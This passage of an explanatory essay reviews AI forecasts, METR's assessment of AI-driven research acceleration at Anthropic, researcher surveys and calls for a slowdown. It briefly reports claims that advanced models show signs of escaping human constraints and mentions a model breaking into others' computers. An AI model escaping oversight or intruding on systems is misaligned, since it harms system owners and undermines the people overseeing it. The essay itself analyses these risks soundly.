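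He was much less wrong about the direction. Anthropic says its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude writes much of it while the engineer directs and reviews. It says this figure "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, since more code is not always better.

| Speaker | Forecast | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
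|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry as a whole |
| Musk | AI is smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Probably wrong even at Anthropic |
| Hassabis | DeepMind and mathematicians solve a Millennium Prize problem | About July 2026 | OpenAI solved one in September |
| Altman | AI likely works out novel insights | End of 2026 | Right |
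| Amodei | AI is broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things | End of 2027 | Open |
| Altman | AGI during Trump's second term | January 2029 | Open |
| Amodei | Unemployment could reach 10–20% | May 2030 | Open; US rate was 4.2% in June 2026 |

The leaders did best when they predicted a particular intellectual achievement and worst when they predicted that AI would do all of something, or do it better than everyone. AI only has to succeed once to discover a proof, but to write nearly all code it must succeed almost every time, in thousands of companies with old software and cautious managers. Three forecasts of this broader kind in the table are still open, so the leaders' record could get much worse.

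### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most important claim in a singularity forecast is that AI will accelerate its own development. Until autumn 2026, the evidence for this came almost entirely from companies that profit if people believe it. Then Anthropic let a team from METR examine its internal data from mid-August to late October. The team saw results for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 people.

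METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation for the speedup, and found no shortage of data or computing power holding progress back.

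METR tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, and the pace would be about 1.2 without it. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

These numbers are uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, and much real research is messier. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before METR published, and it removed most of what the team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's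 judgement, although METR is not paid for such work and receives only access to the companies' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, because people inside the companies had been reporting a speed-up for months.

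METR also compared Anthropic's public account with the private evidence, and said that the company's August 2026 risk report "overall understates" how much development was accelerating. On this subject, Anthropic's report claimed less than the company's evidence supported, rather than hyping its progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

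Doubling the pace of progress may take far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains the reasoning in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

1. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. If each supplied half of the old progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply three times as much as before to double the total. If methods supplied two thirds, they must supply 2.5 times as much.
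2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that output rises with the square root of each. With the same computing power, finding methods three times as fast then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times as fast, which means four to nine times as much labour.
3. Easy improvements run out sooner when people find them faster. After several months of this, keeping up the new pace might take about ten times as much labour.

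Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure of ten. But people are poor judges of this. METR found in an early 2025 experiment that experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI has improved greatly since then and very likely does make programmers faster now, but the experiment is a good reason not to rely on the staff's estimate. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on her second step. If labour matters more than computing power, a smaller increase is enough.

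The assessment supports Amodei's statement in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen, at least at his company, but it doesn't show that AI can run the process alone. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This new forecast depends on whether each improvement keeps making the next one easier.

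### Two scenarios and a wall

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a year-by-year scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it, excitement about chatbots grows and AI assistants become common by 2026. Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. Its timeline was sometimes too slow. It had AI mastering the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a program from Meta came close in 2022. It also exaggerated the political effects, with AI propaganda and censorship splitting the internet into hostile territories.

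One good scenario is some evidence of skill, but hardly anyone goes back to the 2021 scenarios that were dull or wrong.

Kokotajlo's next scenario, "AI 2027", published with four co-authors in April 2025, is much bolder. In it, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. Mowshowitz judges that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. The scenario has therefore done well on the part that can be scored so far, but the predictions that made it famous are about events still in the future and shouldn't get credit yet. The five authors didn't all think 2027 was the most likely year. One of them, Eli Lifland, at one point gave a median date for AGI of around 2031.

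Sceptics who said that progress had stalled have done badly. In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay in the magazine *Nautilus* called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning is the method behind today's language models, and within five years systems built on it had won Olympiad gold and solved Millennium Prize problems. Marcus can reply that he was arguing against simply making models bigger, and that developers have since added other techniques, including training models to reason step by step and checking their proofs with separate software. That is a fair point about how the progress happened, but a reader who took the title as a forecast would still have been badly misled.

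Marcus did much better against Musk. He offered to bet that AI would not be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, and he was right. Sceptics have wrongly claimed that AI would never do some things, or not for decades, but they were right that the most impatient founders were predicting dates that were too early.

### Jobs, growth and daily life

People can forecast AI's abilities well and still misjudge its effects on the world. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast both in a survey. Most were early in their careers, and as a group they were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

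| Subject | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

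The forecasts of test scores were good, though they underestimated progress more often than they overestimated it. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on these questions than people who expected them later. Like the 2022 tournament, the survey shows that people can agree about next year's test scores and still draw conclusions from them that are decades apart about when human-level machines will arrive.

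The error in the revenue forecast is surprising, and the outdated starting figure that the survey gave participants explains only part of it. Someone who started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple in a year would have forecast $19 billion, but it grew almost fivefold, to about $30 billion. This growth suggests that customers found the models useful. It counts against the common view, put forward by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Even so, $30 billion is about 0.1 per cent of the American economy, and companies can spend a lot on AI before it changes how they work.

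So far there is little evidence for the boldest forecasts about jobs. Unemployment has stayed low, although employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. LEAP's experts expect white-collar employment to grow by about 2 per cent by 2030 rather than collapse, though past trends imply growth of 6.8 per cent. They also expect large technology companies to keep hiring few beginners, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The explosive growth that MacAskill bet on has not happened yet, but his bet runs until the end of 2033.

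Self-driving cars show why the delay can be long. The median LEAP expert expected them to provide 7.3 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27 per cent at the end of 2024. Mayland forecast 2.2 per cent. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because a company with a working car must still build thousands more and satisfy regulators city by city.

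Even in mathematics, where work doesn't need regulatory approval, a result can arrive before its benefits. Two weeks after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were not learning much from the solution. They had wanted the answer partly for the ideas they expected to discover while solving the problem, and they still have to work those out from a proof that no person wrote.

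## How AI researchers and governments have responded

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers thought a singularity unlikely and suggested telling the public so. In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Opinion changed a lot between those dates, including among people who don't sell AI. But most researchers still expect human-level machines much later than the leaders of AI companies do.

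### The 2009 panel and Etzioni's question

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, who later made the remark about overpopulation on Mars. The panel talked by email and telephone for several months and met in California in February 2009.

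*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report by the panel's chairs, describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a "coming singularity". The group suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to nearer problems, such as privacy and criminal uses of AI. The report gives few reasons for the scepticism, though it mentions that AI scientists found progress somewhat disappointing. It gives no vote or probability, so "low likelihood" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million. Some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion".

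Selman, one of the chairs, later recalled in his talk *Intelligence Explosion* that warnings of risk had come from outside the field and had struck the panel as alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He said that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

Another member of the panel, Oren Etzioni, ran the Allen Institute for AI. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it honours for long and significant contributions. The question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent "never".

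Etzioni concluded from a survey of experts that few saw AI as a threat to humanity, and reported this in *MIT Technology Review*. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell, one of the best-known researchers warning about the danger, had himself answered "more than 25 years". He and Dafoe noted that Etzioni could just as easily have reported that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

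The same 80 replies supported both headlines because the answer "more than 25 years" covers both 2042 and 2500. The Fellows were right about the part of their forecast that can already be checked, since no machine met the definition in March 2026.

### What thousands of researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has run larger surveys with almost identical questions each time. Some participants forecast "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI. Others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates below are those by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of each.

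| Survey | Conferences and journals covered | Replies | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which surveyed researchers expected machine intelligence moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, but this did not cause the shift, because Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers from the added conferences held similar opinions to the rest. Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. Across the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them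 it moved later.

The forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet respondents in 2023 expected machines to reach the job milestone 69 years after the task milestone. Half the participants named the years by which they thought machine intelligence would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving, and their 50 per cent date was 17 years away. The others estimated the chance that it would arrive within set periods, such as 10, 20 or 50 years, and their 50 per cent date was 34 years away. Both figures are shorter than the 37 years in the 2022 forecast, so the evidence for a move towards earlier dates is much stronger than the evidence for 2047 itself.

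Critics have also asked whether people who worry about AI were more likely to reply. About 15 per cent of those invited in 2023 took part, compared with 22 per cent of the 1,634 people invited in 2016, according to the blog Slate Star Codex. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that most participants were paid, which should attract people with no strong views. Participants who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or something similarly bad as everyone else, 5 per cent. That is good evidence that worried activists did not produce the figure, but it also shows that many participants answered without having thought much about the subject.

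The survey supports the company leaders' critics on timing. Fifteen months before Amodei forecast that AI would be broadly better than people by 2026 or 2027, researchers had put the chance of a somewhat stricter achievement by 2027 at 10 per cent. They were much less dismissive of an intelligence explosion than the 2009 panel. The questionnaire described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median researcher gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median estimate was only a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, rising to 60 per cent within thirty years.

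AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still listed the 2023 results as the most recent from a large survey of this kind. Those results are older than the first models trained to reason step by step. The LEAP panel's 2026 forecasts are newer, but the panel uses a different definition and mix of people, so comparing the two does not show whether researchers have changed their minds since 2023.

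Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 51 per cent of AI researchers said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24 per cent disagreed. The question gave no date, so researchers who agreed may still think AGI is distant.

### Would scaling be enough?

The survey that sceptics quote most often was about how AGI might be built, not when it might arrive. In 2025 the AAAI reported that 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means making models bigger and training them with more data and computing power. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took the same view of language models.

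Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher and AAAI Fellow, went further and accused the companies of seeking attention. In his parody, a chief executive says that AI is so dangerous "that only I can operate it". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI and responsibility at Cambridge, gave Barfield the kinder explanation that people who are optimistic about present techniques may simply go to work for the companies.

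Since then AI has won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and solved two Millennium Prize problems. Developers did more than scale up their older methods, so this does not disprove the view of the 76 per cent who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI. But that view never implied that AGI was far off. A researcher could expect scaling to fail and still expect someone to find the missing method within five years. Journalists quoted the 76 per cent to dispute Altman's dates, although the researchers had answered a question about how AGI would arrive, not when.

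### Does anybody know how to build it?

Newport disputes the forecasts, arguing that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that "many, many key technical innovations" still lie ahead. He thinks the companies avoid this difficulty by saying that their models will work out the answer themselves. He calls that a "rhetorical crutch" because it lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without engaging with technical details.

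The best reply to Newport is that researchers don't need a blueprint if they have a process that keeps finding improvements. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that self-improvement was an abstract and futuristic idea "until recently", but he now finds it plausible because AI can program, do mathematics and research, use tools, and work coherently for long periods. METR's measurements at Anthropic supply some of the technical detail that Newport says is missing. Conitzer also argues that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about where self-improvement would lead. This supports Newport's point that nobody can describe the route to superintelligence, though he is wrong to treat self-improvement as only a story.

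Nobody can describe the route to an AI singularity, but a missing idea can turn up quickly. Dafoe and Russell recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a hand-picked case, however. Physicists have understood nuclear fusion since the 1930s, but no fusion power station sells electricity yet.

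Newport thinks the companies can do harm. He describes the break-in at Hugging Face as negligence, and compares it to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a contest. He wants governments to intervene, and argues that this would not hold back AI in general because systems that study proteins or drive cars have little to do with large language models.

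### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their doubts on how technologies spread. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building products that use it, and adopting those products. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system still has to test it, train its doctors, settle who is liable for mistakes and change its routines. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, and at a similar pace.

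This argument is strong for hospitals, and the low unemployment figures so far fit it. It is much weaker for the AI companies' own research departments, which can use a new model as soon as it is ready, without a regulator's permission. A model that breaks into other people's computers also does not need anyone to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that faster research only produces more methods that have to spread, and that physical experiments will limit the speed of progress. They and the forecasters therefore disagree about whether an AI could do something drastic before most organisations had chosen to rely on it.

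The two camps have tried to identify where they differ. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of shared views with several people who worked on "AI 2027". They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it in the near future. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about how likely such an AGI is.

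Williams, writing a year later, counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly, don't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete and don't assume that human abilities are beyond the reach of machines. His own doubts rest partly on the rule that "crazy things rarely happen". But the superforecasters of 2022 relied on much the same caution when they all but ruled out Olympiad gold for AI. The rule is a sensible starting point, but it should count for less as measurements of a particular change accumulate. Williams still thinks the chance that forecasts of dramatic change are right should weigh heavily on what societies decide to do.

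### Near enough to act

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, believe the danger from AI is close enough to require action now. In 2023 Bengio put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. One can hold this position without being confident about the date. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues by comparison that governments would put some time into planning if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030 or of another giant pandemic.

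The obvious weakness of Bengio's 20 per cent is that he judged it rather than calculated it, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows that great scientists can misjudge what their inventions will do. Other researchers seem less preoccupied with the danger. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and existential threats were not the main answer. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a near certainty of more misinformation may well mention misinformation first.

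How reliable the numbers need to be depends on what Bengio and Hinton want done. A government can justify monitoring the leading companies with a rough guess, because monitoring is cheap. Stopping a line of research that might cure diseases would require much better evidence, or a good reason to think it would come too late.

### Statements and resignations

Researchers have also issued joint statements, and their demands have grown. In 2023 hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for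 building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

The signatories have no obvious commercial interest in common. But most of the famous ones had no special knowledge of AI, so their signatures show how far the worry has spread without adding to the technical case. Someone could also support a ban on superintelligence while expecting it to be fifty years away, so signing does not imply a belief that it is near.

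In July 2026, AI company employees including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for the tools to slow automated AI research if that became necessary. In September, Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and other institutions to impose a restraint that no company could safely adopt alone.

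Critics are suspicious of people who call for a slowdown in AI development while continuing it themselves, but a simple game shows how such people could be sincere. Suppose that two companies each gain 10 if both hold back and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gains 15 and the other gets 2. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer an enforced slowdown. The numbers are invented, and they represent a case in which racing is only moderately dangerous. If a company believed that its own racing would probably end in disaster, racing alone might be worth −50 to it, and it should hold back even without an agreement. Executives who race reluctantly must therefore think that the danger is smaller than that, or that a rival that won the race would be more dangerous than they are.

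On 8 October 2026 Bengio published an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", rejecting the view that safety-minded people should stay and do what they can. An employee could object that the companies would carry on with less careful staff. Whether that is a good reason to stay depends on how much influence she has, and Anthropic's recent transfers of staff to safety work suggest that some employees have a good deal. But every careful researcher who stays also helps her company look responsible.

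Many researchers outside the companies now want restraint too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the survey Tech Brew covered the year before, four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible. The two questions differ too much to measure a trend.

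### Beijing and Washington

The Chinese warning came in a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. The essay said that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

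China has been less welcoming of American warnings. In September TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic". A government can believe that AI is dangerous and still suspect that a rival who is ahead wants to halt the race to keep its lead.

American officials have mostly described AI as a contest to win. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and in September 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer dismissed the warnings from Anthropic's staff as a "doom loop".

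Experts on security and foreign policy are more worried than that official. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. According to the think tank's companion report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), 47 per cent of the respondents had worked for the Defense Department and 93 per cent had already dealt with AI policy, so they do not represent security officials in general. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, from July, reports that almost all the experts agreed that governments were failing to keep up with AI and that its future abilities were highly uncertain, but that they disagreed about almost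 everything else.

### What bodies that sell no AI have to gain

When a Communist Party journal warns of an intelligence explosion, the warning counts against the theory that the whole idea is a sales pitch by American companies such as Anthropic, because the journal has no commercial interest in promoting them. Such warnings do much less to answer the broader charge that the claims go beyond the evidence, since people with nothing to sell can repeat an exaggeration they have heard.

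These bodies also have their own interests. A warning about uncontrollable machines helps a government that wants tighter control over its technology companies, and it helps China present itself as a responsible power when countries negotiate rules for AI. Security experts become more important when there is a new threat. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban on superintelligence, also supported the survey of national security professionals. The survey and the call are therefore not independent signs of concern, though this does not make the survey answers false.

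Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND advise governments to plan for AGI as they plan for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. RAND sells no AI and says its donors do not influence its findings. However, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, while human researchers directed them and checked and revised the text. Readers can judge the advice without trusting RAND or the models, because it includes triggers that anyone with the right data could check. For example, governments should rethink their assumptions if AI automates more than half of AI research or can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own.

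An official endorsement is most useful when the government has done its own tests, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Anthropic's Mythos model. If the *Qiushi* essay's warning about escaping models is based on reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, it shows that Beijing takes those reports seriously but adds no new evidence that they are right.
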